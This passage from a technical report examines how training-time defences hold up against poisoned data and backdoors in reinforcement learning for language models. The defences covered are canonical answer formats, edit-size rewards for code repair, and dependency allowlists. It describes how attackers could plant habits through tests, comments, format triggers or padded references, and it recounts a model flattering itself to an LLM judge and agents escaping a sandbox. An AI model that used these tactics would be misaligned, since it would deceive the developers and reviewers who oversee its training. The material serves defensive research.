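Three of the four closed models lost nothing when the prompt only asked for a format, but enforcement hurt GPT-5.4 nano badly. It handled JSON well, but its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points when the decoder enforced XML and by 28.7 points with LaTeX. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. With the same XML prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI tuned the newer model's structured output for JSON. Developers who design an unusual format for security should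 therefore measure accuracy with enforcement switched on.

### Why studies disagree about the tax

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the debate by reporting large losses on reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K in plain text, but only 49.3% when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema, meaning a list of required fields. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so broken syntax does not explain the drop. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields, the model scored 74.7%. On another task, joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. A different field order might have avoided much of the loss on this task.

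Will Kurt repeated the experiments and found that structured output improved the results. He attributed the earlier losses to prompts that were not comparable across formats, according to Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on eight tasks with matching prompts in JSON, XML and YAML, and found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

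The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. The five scenarios that showed an effect come from three combinations. In one of these the format helped, with YAML raising accuracy on the letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%. At the stricter threshold of 5%, two of the 24 combinations showed an effect, when chance alone would produce about one. This is good evidence against large losses in GPT-4o on these tasks, but GPT-4o already solved about 95% of the GSM8K problems, so any difficulty added by the format would be hard to detect there. For small models, Yuan and colleagues found effects in 7 of 24 scenarios.

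Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, proposes that a format does harm when the task already demands nearly everything the model can do, which fits most of these results. Fan's main test used a long JSON schema that required the model to restate the problem, list every known value, verify each step and suggest another method. On GSM8K, this changed no model's accuracy by more than four points. On the hardest problems from MATH, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 89.3% to 88.7%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. When the same content was requested in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7% and GPT-4o-mini 53.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only part of the loss.

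Most of Haiku's 36-point drop came from a 2,048-token limit, which cut off 49% of its JSON outputs. With 8,192 tokens, the drop shrank to 4.7 points. GPT-4o-mini's outputs had fit within the original limit, and a larger one barely helped. Fan also cites *The Constraint Tax* (2026), in which small models lost up to 8.7 points under enforcement that made every output valid.

Fan then varied the schema. The table gives accuracy on the hard MATH problems.

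| Required output | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning and answer | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON with an answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON with one reasoning field, then the answer | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON with an approach, numbered steps and the answer | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| The long schema | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

Requiring a single reasoning field followed by an answer barely reduced these models' performance. This probably explains why Haiku's performance did not drop in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which used a similarly short schema, but dropped sharply in Fan's. A developer who needs only a predictable place to find the answer can use the short schema.

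It is less clear whether a required format lowers the strongest models' accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free form on 133 AIME problems and 91.0% in JSON. The results differed on only 13 problems, 10 of which it solved only in free form, so the gap could be chance. Sonnet appeared unaffected, but that is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's service, since Sonnet's other scores remained stable.

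### When a constraint helps

A format can improve accuracy when it excludes wrong answers. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose considerably more accurately among 49 medical diagnoses, probably because it kept the model to the permitted options. SmolLM3-3B scored below chance on Lee and colleagues' four-option science questions in free form, and several formats raised its score in the same way. Formats can also lead a model to reason more carefully. GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points on the logic puzzles when the prompt asked for JSON, and Lee and colleagues found that its free-form failures were mostly genuine reasoning errors.

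The effect of a required format also depends on the starting model. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo) compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helps base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but often makes instruction-tuned models worse at tasks that require generating text. Developers sometimes start RLVR from a base model, in which case a required format may do less harm than most of these benchmarks suggest.

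Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to rules about presentation. In programming, a constraint can also rule out errors. For example, a decoder that tracks data types can block a call that passes text to a function that requires a number. This can improve accuracy, but the model can still choose between programs whose types are correct.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

The most reliable remedy for the loss from a required format is to let the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards. In the two-pass version, the model answers in ordinary text and a second call converts the answer. This roughly doubles the number of tokens, but Lee and colleagues found that it significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format and worsened them for 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. A reasoning model can do both steps in one pass by thinking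 in a hidden scratchpad before it writes the formatted answer. This improved results for 43 combinations and worsened them for 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points, but it didn't fix the loss in writing quality. Fan used a single prompt that asked for free reasoning and then JSON, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

The remedy seems to work because required formats tend to shorten the reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-form outputs for the same question. Answers changed from right to wrong most often where the format had changed the output's length the most. Fan tested an extreme case by forcing GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, which in practice left no visible reasoning. Accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) raises the related concern that a required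 output format may make agents less likely to call tools.

This remedy restores accuracy by bringing back unchecked free text, which is a security problem. An integer from 0 to 999 carries at most about 10 bits, while 500 tokens of reasoning with only half a bit of choice per token carry 250 bits. Blagoev and colleagues' planted phrase appeared at the start of the reasoning, where rules about the final answer don't apply. In a two-pass system, the second call might drop such a phrase from the delivered answer, but if the developer trains the model on the first pass, GRPO still reinforces the phrase there.

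Putting the reasoning inside a strict format doesn't solve this. Lee and colleagues' XML grammar accepts any text without angle brackets between its reasoning tags, so the decoder constrains only the tags. Fan's answer-only schema has no field for reasoning, and GPT-4o's accuracy with it was 17.0%. Haiku's accuracy did not fall, possibly because the prompt only requested the format and could not prevent reasoning.

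There is also a theoretical reason to expect a loss. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems, but the class probably excludes many calculations that need a long chain of steps.

A developer could compromise by limiting the length of the reasoning, but the limit has to suit the model as well as the task. On problems that Sonnet and Haiku both solved in free form, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665, so a limit that is generous for Sonnet would cut off most of Haiku's reasoning.

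### Tasks without a canonical answer

Mathematics problems can often have integer answers, as in *DAPO*, but there is no single correct summary of a report or description of a photograph. A developer who insists on canonical answers has to rewrite such tasks or leave them out. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) rewrote some and left out others when they built a reinforcement learning dataset for models that answer questions about images.

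They began with more than 250 candidate datasets. They first dropped those with few examples, most of those with low-resolution images, and those with yes-or-no questions, which are easy to guess. They then looked at about 50 examples from each of the remaining 100 or so and kept 59 datasets whose answers were almost always correct, unambiguous and in a form their reward programs could check. This process removed about three-quarters of the candidates, though often for reasons unrelated to the answer format.

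Sarch and colleagues then filtered individual examples. One language model removed vague questions and those without a single objectively correct answer. Another rewrote the reference answers by deleting units and currency symbols, converting numbers to decimals and reducing multiple-choice answers to a letter. Except in the category reserved for captions and open-ended instructions, they discarded examples with several answers, symbolic expressions that did not reduce to a number, or descriptions that a checker would have to compare by meaning. Putting all numerical reference answers in one notation would also rule out a backdoor based on the choice between fractions and decimals.

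These steps had little overall effect on accuracy. Rewriting and filtering the answers raised the score on general-knowledge and recognition tasks by 2.1 points and changed the scores on charts and science by 0.1. Filtering the questions raised the score on spatial tasks by 1.9 points but lowered the science score by 1.8.

Leaving out open-ended tasks did much more damage. This evidence comes from reinforcement learning itself, though with clean data. Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on their five categories with checkable answers. Its score on captions and instruction following fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it began to give terse answers to everything. Clearer instructions in the prompt raised the score to 47.7. It rose above its starting point, to 70.6, only when the researchers added open-ended tasks and used a language model to judge the free-form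 answers.

Including those tasks but grading them like mathematics did not work either. With Math-Verify as the only checker, the model scored 34.3 on captions and instruction following. Its average across all six categories was 51.8, slightly below its 52.4 before training. The model trained with a separate reward for each kind of answer averaged 57.2.

The judge introduced its own false positives. In early runs the model learned to praise its own answers and to invent precise details, such as the width in pixels of a gap in a screenshot. Sarch and colleagues stopped this by instructing the judge to give the lowest score to any response that evaluated itself. They could write that rule because the behavior was easy to notice, but a planted habit might not be. A developer might therefore accept tasks from outside suppliers only if they have canonical answers, and produce the open-ended ones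 in-house.

### Fewer choices, but not the developer's choices

Required formats also affect which answer a model gives when many are equally good. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked each model 31 questions such as "Name a tree", first in ordinary chat and then with a request to reply in JSON. When the models were asked to pick a word, the most common answer rose from 41% of replies to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Average surprisal across all the questions, which measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with those of the other models, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Enforcing the format, rather than just requesting it, reduced surprisal by only another 0.03 bits.

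XML reduced variety about as much as JSON, while YAML and comma-separated values had no reliable effect across the full set of questions. Asking for the answer in square brackets increased variety. Parikh suggests that much of the reduction comes from training models to use tools, which usually exchange data in JSON or XML.

Formatting in the prompt can have a similar effect. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, compared bare instructions with the same instructions inside a chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. With the template, five models gave less varied answers on most of nine tasks, which included completing stories and inventing news. These experiments required no output format, so they support Parikh's result only indirectly.

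This loss of variety hurts brainstorming and creative writing. It could also slow RLVR, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of identical outputs. A developer trying to remove free choices might welcome it, but the format doesn't let the developer decide which option the model favors. In 28 of Parikh's 31 categories, the most common answer in chat was also the most common in JSON, so if poisoning had already made one option the most common, a required format could make it even more common.

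A format can produce behavior that is absent in chat. When Parikh asked Claude Fable 5 to name a color, it never answered "cerulean" in chat but always did in JSON. As far as anyone knows, nobody had poisoned the model to do this, but an attacker could exploit the same dependence on format by making the required format the trigger for a backdoor. A developer who tested the model only in chat would not find the backdoor.

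## Can code edits be held to the smallest change that works?

A bug fix has no single canonical text, but a developer can measure how much a model's fix changes the original program and reward the smallest change that passes the tests. This discourages choices the tests don't check, such as renaming a variable or adding a helper function.

A large patch helps an attacker in two ways. A planted habit can appear in any added line that doesn't change the test results and still earn the reward. A reviewer also has more code to read, and is more likely to miss an unfamiliar import among 60 lines of input checks than in a one-line patch.

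RLVR on repair tasks can make patches larger. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to repair Python and Verilog (a hardware description language), rewarding only correctness. The repairs became more accurate but also larger, with the number of line edits eventually exceeding 60% of the original program's line count. On Verilog, a 7-billion-parameter model's Pass@1 (the share of tasks solved by a single attempt) rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of attempts that passed with no more edits than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

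### Measuring the excess

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measure edits in Python's own tokens, which are its keywords, names, operators and punctuation marks. The token edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) between two programs is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer program gives a number *d* between 0 and 1. If *C* is the buggy program, *G* the known smallest fix and *M* the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

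*E*(*M*) = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

Suppose a function of 110 tokens contains `<` where it needs `<=`. The fix replaces one token, so *d*(*G*, *C*) is 1/110, or 0.009. If a model makes this fix and also inserts 20 tokens elsewhere, its version is 130 tokens long and 21 edits away from the original. Its distance is 21/130, or 0.162, and its excess is 0.152.

Zhu and colleagues' main example is an off-by-one error in a function from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming tasks. Changing one line fixes it, and the corrected function passes all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, data type conversion, missing-value handling and curve resampling. Its version passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median patch inserted between 2 and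 60 lines, depending on the model.

The functions in their benchmark average about 11 tokens a line, so 60 lines would be roughly 640 tokens. Even at half a bit of choice per token, the tests would leave about 320 bits unconstrained.

Smaller patches also seem easier to review. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. In 94.8% of the pairs where they reached a majority, they found the patch with the lower excess distance easier to review. However, they were judging readability and were not asked to find planted code.

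### Asking for smaller edits

To build a benchmark with known smallest fixes, Zhu and colleagues took 400 correct BigCodeBench solutions and injected one or two small bugs into each, such as a flipped comparison or a shifted list index. They kept a task only if the buggy program failed its tests. Reversing the injected bugs is then a known repair. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none affects more than two lines.

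They tested 50 model configurations, first with a plain request to fix the function and then with the added words "but keep as much of the original code as possible". This preservation instruction lowered the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised Pass@1 by 2.3 percentage points. The table shows five of the configurations, all using reasoning.

| Model | Pass@1, plain request | Excess, plain request | Pass@1, with instruction | Excess, with instruction |
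|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.097 | 87.8% | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |

Accuracy therefore doesn't require large edits, since Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest Pass@1 in this group and nearly the smallest edits. A stricter instruction can reduce excess further. When Zhu and colleagues gave the smaller model Qwen3-14B a three-line limit, its excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024 and its Pass@1 barely changed.

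Most of the unneeded code is the kind a careful programmer might add. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad validation or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again instead of repairing it. More worrying for security, 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects in ways the tests missed. An attacker's addition could go unnoticed among so many ordinary ones.

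Telling a model in the prompt to make minimal edits is a weak defense, partly because an attacker who controls the prompt can leave the instruction out. Models also follow it unevenly. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gave nine models this instruction and measured precision, roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of tasks, but its precision was 39.7%. Letting models retry or showing them the test results improved their pass rates but not their precision. On a harder set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of tasks with 60.9% precision, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8% with 77.8% precision.

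Agents that work on whole repositories leave unneeded code too. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,724 patches that resolved tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that 2,717 of the patches' 15,191 code units, about 18%, were unneeded.

### A reward that counts tokens

Training can make the preference for small edits part of the policy, so that it no longer depends on the prompt. Zhu and colleagues gave each repair the reward

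*r*(*M*) = 0.1 − *E*(*M*) if the repair passes, and −0.2 if it fails

The table applies this to the 110-token function with the wrong comparison sign.

| Repair | Excess distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the one wrong token | 0 | 0.100 |
| Also inserts 20 tokens | 0.152 | −0.052 |
| Also inserts 47 tokens | 0.297 | −0.197 |
| Also inserts 60 tokens | 0.350 | −0.250 |
| Also inserts 640 tokens | 0.846 | −0.746 |
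| Fails the tests | any | −0.200 |

The training method, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, so a negative reward alone does not make an output less likely. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, this one still favors smaller repairs when every output in a group passes, so it narrows the choice among correct outputs.

A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 gets a lower reward than a failed one. In the example, that limit is 47 inserted tokens, or four to five lines. Suppose two of 16 outputs pass with an excess of 0.4 and the other 14 fail. The average reward is −0.2125, so the two working repairs have an advantage of −0.0875 and the failures have one of +0.0125, and the update makes the working repairs less likely.

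This ordering suits a developer who worries more about planted code than failed repairs, since a failed repair is easy to discard. But it also teaches the model to prefer a small wrong answer to a large right one. That did little visible harm in these experiments, probably because every task had a small fix to find. Pass@1 on unfamiliar bugs was 78.2%, compared with 73.5% for a model trained on correctness alone, and the average excess was 0.050 instead of 0.189. If a model could solve some tasks only by rewriting the function, it might learn not to attempt them. Lowering the failure reward to −1 avoids this, because the excess can't exceed 1, so a passing repair never scores below −0.9.

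### Imitation, preferences and reinforcement

Zhu and colleagues compared this reward with three other ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, to make small edits. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the known smallest fixes. The second was fine-tuning on the model's own repairs, using the three smallest passing ones from eight attempts. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with the smallest passing repair as the better answer and the largest as the worse.

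They tested each model on the bug types it had trained on, on 20 unfamiliar types, and on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark on which the model scored 32.6% before training.

| Training method | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Pass@1, unfamiliar bugs | Excess, unfamiliar bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
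| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training on the known fixes worked best on familiar bugs, but the model solved fewer than half of the unfamiliar ones and lost almost half of its LiveCodeBench score. Its excess on unfamiliar bugs was tiny, but that figure counts only the repairs that passed. Reinforcement learning matched DPO's accuracy on unfamiliar bugs with about half the excess, and it was the only method that didn't reduce the LiveCodeBench score. It used 16 attempts per program while DPO used eight, but this explains little of its advantage, because with eight attempts it still reached 76.3% with an excess of 0.030.

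The methods also differ in how they expose the model to a poisoned reference fix. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the reference's text, including anything an attacker has put there. The reinforcement learning reward uses only the reference's distance from the buggy program. That distance is the same for every repair of a given program, so it affects how a passing repair compares with a failure but not how two passing repairs compare. An attacker who pads the reference makes large passing repairs score higher than failures, but the smallest passing repair still gets the highest reward.

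The trained models also made fewer unnecessary changes when fixing real bugs in another language. Zhu and colleagues tested them on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, using only bugs confined to a single method. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate changed little, from 7.4% to 7.0%. A 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. The excess figures cover only the few bugs that such small models can fix.

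### Scoring size without a known smallest fix

Most real code has no injected bug to undo, so the developer needs another standard for the size of an edit. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) use the size of a human programmer's change. They collected changes to open-source Rust projects, had language models rewrite the original functions, and then asked models to apply the programmers' changes to the rewritten functions.

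In this setup, models also tended to edit unfamiliar code more heavily. In 14 of 16 pairings, an open-weight model changed more of another model's code than of its own, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. If the same holds for training environments, models may make larger edits when the starting files come from outside suppliers.

CROCODIL's reward is the product of a similarity score and an execution score:

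*R* = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × *D*ₘ/*D*ₕ) × (0.2*b* + 0.4*p*₁ + 0.4*p*₂)

*D*ₘ measures the model's edit as (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1), and *D*ₕ does the same for the human developer's edit. *b* is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise. *p*₁ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and *p*₂ is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. Because the reward is the product of the two scores, a tiny edit gets no reward if the code doesn't compile.

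A complete edit of the human developer's size earns 1/1.33, or 0.75. But a model that returns the function unchanged can earn almost 0.6 if the function compiles and passes its old tests, about the same as a fully correct edit with twice the human developer's *D*. This may help explain why Olmo 3 7B, the model that Zhong and colleagues trained, returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of its outputs. It also left some requested changes unfinished, especially when it had to rename something throughout a function.

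CROCODIL still reduced excess editing. On functions written by Qwen3.5 35B, the average edit shrank from 413 to 233 characters, and the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. The pass rate also rose on functions written by three other models, but it fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on functions Olmo 3 7B wrote itself. The average edit sizes include failed edits. On the Qwen functions that the model edited correctly both before and after training, the average edit shrank only from 93 to 74 characters. The same comparison on functions by Olmo 3.1 32B showed no reduction, with averages of 94 and 96 characters. Prompting this small model to make minimal edits didn't reliably shrink its edits.

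Comparing edits with a human developer's reference edit gives some influence to an attacker who supplies that reference. With an honest reference, a correct edit that matches its *D* earns 0.75, and one with ten times its *D* earns 0.23. If the attacker inflates the reference's *D* tenfold, the same two edits earn 0.97 and 0.75. This greatly weakens the penalty for the larger edit but doesn't remove it.

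Ke and colleagues' method, PRepair, compares the passing repairs in a group with one another, so its reward needs no reference edit. In its best configuration, the smallest passing repair gets a reward close to 1, the largest gets close to 0.95, and every failure gets 0. This small penalty is enough because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences when every output passes. On Python repairs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRepair reached a Pass@1 of 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for training on correctness alone. The share of attempts that passed with no more edits than the reference rose from 47.4% to 81.6%. On Verilog, where correctness-only training had cut that share to 8.5%, PRepair raised it to 68.1%.

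PRepair penalizes large edits only when at least 80% of a group's outputs pass, so that the model learns to solve a task before it learns to keep its edits small. An attacker could exploit this by supplying tasks that the model usually fails, where a large passing repair earns as much reward as a small one.

### When the smallest change is the wrong target

A smallest-change rule suits bug fixes, which are only part of programming. *Can It Edit?* (2023) divides code edits into those that correct errors, those that improve existing features and those that meet new requirements, and its benchmark has 35 problems of each kind. The last two kinds have no error to undo. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude new features and architectural refactoring, where the user may want a broad rewrite. CROCODIL can handle some new requirements, because the human developer's edit indicates how large the change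 should be, but each of its tasks covers only one function.

Even for a bug fix, a larger edit can be reasonable. When Zhu and colleagues examined 100 passing repairs with high excess distances, they judged 79 to contain unnecessary edits and 17 to be valid alternative fixes, with four unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, a high excess distance wrongly indicated unnecessary edits in 17.7% of these repairs. Some correct repairs also changed fewer tokens than the reference fix, which produced the negative excess in the training comparison.

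*Precise Debugging Benchmark* handles alternative fixes better by running tests. It inserts the model's version of each repair into an otherwise correct program and searches for the smallest part of the edit that still passes. This credits a fix that differs from the reference, within a tolerance of one or two lines. However, it takes many more test runs than counting tokens, and it depends on the tests to determine which lines are necessary.

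Dividing by program length also allows larger edits in longer programs. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that changing one line in three counts the same as changing 10 in 30, although the second change takes more work to review. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, a one-token fix in a 1,100-token function could come with about 470 inserted tokens before it scored below a failure, ten times as many as in the shorter function. A fixed limit on added tokens would remove this extra allowance for long files.

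### Small patches can still do harm

None of these training studies included poisoned data, so nobody has measured whether an edit penalty stops a planted habit. The reward formulas suggest it would help in some cases. If some passing repairs contain a needless import and others don't, the import adds tokens, so training should make it less likely. But if every output in a group contains the import, they all receive nearly the same penalty, which cancels out when training subtracts the group average.

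An attacker who controls the tests can overcome the edit penalty. Suppose the tests for the 110-token function pass only if the repair includes a planted line of 10 tokens. A repair with the line has an excess of 0.083 and receives a reward of 0.017, while a clean repair fails and receives −0.2. Training then teaches the model to include the planted line, and the edit penalty mainly teaches it to keep that line short.

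A model can freely change anything the metric ignores. Zhu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both remove comments before measuring distance. This is sensible for measuring changes to working code, but it means that a phrase like the one Blagoev and colleagues planted could appear in a comment without increasing the measured distance. Zhu and colleagues also compare only function bodies, so an import at the top of the file would not be counted. A developer using the metric for security should count changes to the whole file, including comments.

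The smallest patch that passes may also remove something the program needs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) studied three early repair programs that searched for any change that made the tests pass. One of them, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a line or returning early from a function. Some of the three programs' patches introduced new security flaws, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

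Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality, to show how little a patch had to do to pass the tests. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18. When they reran GenProg with tests that exposed its incorrect patches, it produced no patches.

These programs were not language models and were not rewarded for small edits, but a language model trained with such a reward would have the same weakness. If deleting a safety check takes fewer tokens than repairing it, and no test exercises the check, the deletion gets the higher reward. Zhu and colleagues' formula even gives a bonus for changing less than the known fix, because the excess becomes negative. Setting negative values to zero would remove the bonus, but a model could still match an attacker's padded reference without penalty. Stronger tests and a separate security scan are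 a better remedy. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) runs such scans on patches that have already passed their tests, and describes one patch that passed because its tests used only harmless inputs.

A backdoor can be as small as one missing character. In November 2003, someone broke into a server holding a copy of the Linux source code and added two lines to a function called `wait4`. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that the lines looked like a routine check for invalid options. Part of the condition read `current->uid = 0`, where a programmer would expect `current->uid == 0`. In C, `==` tests whether two values are equal and `=` assigns a value, so the code set the user's ID to 0, the administrator's ID, instead of checking it. Any program that called `wait4` with the right pair of options would have gained complete control of the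 machine.

The two lines contain 25 tokens. Adding them to a correct one-token repair of a 110-token function would give an excess of 0.18 and a reward of −0.08, still higher than the reward for a failure. If the legitimate check were already in the file, changing `==` to `=` would replace one token and lower the reward by only 0.009.

Reviewers can miss a change this small. Larry McVoy, who ran the company behind Linux's main code storage system, found the unauthorized change but told the kernel mailing list that he had overlooked the single equals sign until someone else pointed it out (McVoy, 2003). In the same discussion, Szepe (2003) noted that the attacker had added extra parentheses to prevent an automatic compiler warning. McVoy had become suspicious because the change had no record of approval, and checking for that record would have exposed 60 unauthorized lines just as well as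 two.

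## What do dependency allowlists block, and what do they let through?

An import statement adds only a few tokens to a patch but can bring in thousands of lines of someone else's code, so a limit on edit size does little to discourage it. A dependency allowlist can block the import. In Blagoev and colleagues' programming attack, the malicious solutions imported an outside library. If the verifier had given 0 to any program with an unlisted import, those solutions would have had a negative advantage whenever another output in the group passed.

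Developers can enforce an allowlist on import statements, package installation, the exact files installed, or network connections. Each level blocks some things that the others miss.

### Four levels of enforcement

The simplest check reads the program's import statements and compares each module name with the allowlist. It needs almost no computation, but a module and its package can have different names. The package Pillow, for example, provides the module `PIL`, so the checker needs a table that maps module names to package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) used a public table of about 1,157 common import names, which omits rarer ones.

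Import checks are also easy to evade. A Python program can assemble a module's name while it runs and load it with the built-in `importlib`, or it can start the package installer, `pip`, as a separate process. A tampered environment might contain a local file called `requests.py`, which Python would usually load instead of the real `requests` package.

At the installation level, the developer directs `pip` to a private registry that holds only approved packages. The registry checks each requested name against its catalog, including the names of transitive dependencies (packages that other packages require), which never appear in the model's own code. It doesn't check packages already in the container or code that someone has copied into the starting files. The registry software can also have flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents escaped a restricted environment that July through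 an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that relays and stores packages.

A stricter list identifies each allowed file by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing even one byte gives a different hash. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* shows an entry such as `litellm==1.82.6` followed by `--hash=sha256:` and the fingerprint. With `--require-hashes` on, `pip` checks each downloaded file against its recorded hash and refuses any package that has no recorded hash.

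A version number alone is a weaker guarantee than a file hash, because one release can contain several files for different systems. According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), the Python Package Index (PyPI), Python's main public registry, used to accept new files for old releases. An attacker with stolen credentials could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. PyPI knows of no such attack, and since July 2026 it has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer approved, but that file may itself be malicious.

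At the last level, a proxy or firewall checks the destination of each network connection against a list of permitted domains. This can stop a program from sending data to an unlisted server, but it does not distinguish between packages from the same permitted registry. Churilov counted about 857,000 package names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and anyone with an email address can add another.

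### One solution, three violations

The function in the earlier example downloads a list of prices and returns the largest. Suppose the developer permits only `requests` 2.32.3, but a model's solution imports an unlisted package, here called `quickprices`, and installs `requests` 2.31.0 instead of the approved version. The solution also uses `requests` to send a copy of the prices to a statistics server, which the task doesn't call for.

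| Level | Unlisted package | Unlisted version of `requests` | Unneeded use of `requests` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import check | Stops it | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Private registry | Stops it | Stops it if the registry holds only approved versions | Lets it through |
| Hash pins | Stop it | Stop it | Let it through |
| Network list | Stops it only if the program can't reach a public registry | Stops it only if the program can't reach a public registry | Stops it if the server is unlisted |

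The entries assume that the program imports and installs packages in the ordinary way. Even then, only the network list can stop the unneeded use, and only because that use contacts another machine. All four levels would allow a solution that used a listed package to write an extra file or print a company's name. A developer could also list permitted functions, for example allowing `requests.get` but not `requests.post`. That would block the usual way of sending data, but a program can also hide data in the web address it passes to `requests.get`.

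### What current coding agents restrict

The makers of coding agents mostly restrict network destinations. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how developers using its agent Codex can turn internet access on or off for each environment and limit it to certain domains and types of request. By default, OpenAI blocks access while the agent works but lets setup scripts download dependencies beforehand. One preset, "Common dependencies", had 71 entries when Willison described it in June 2025.

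Anthropic gives Claude Code's default cloud environment access to package registries and a list of other domains. Another Anthropic product, which has a sandbox for data analysis, lets users turn off any group of permitted domains except the one for package management. GitHub puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall that allows dependency downloads by default, and adds a warning to the agent's pull request (a proposed change to a project) when the firewall blocks something. For automated workflows, GitHub's *Network Permissions* lets developers permit a whole ecosystem with one word, such as `python` or `node`.

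These settings reduce the risk that an agent leaks data or follows instructions from a malicious website. They do little to narrow the choice of packages, because an agent that can reach PyPI can install anything there unless the developer adds a private registry or hash pins. Codex's default is stricter, since the agent can use only what the setup script installed. But if a laboratory bought an environment and ran the supplier's setup script with internet access, the supplier would choose which packages were installed.

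### Packages that do not exist

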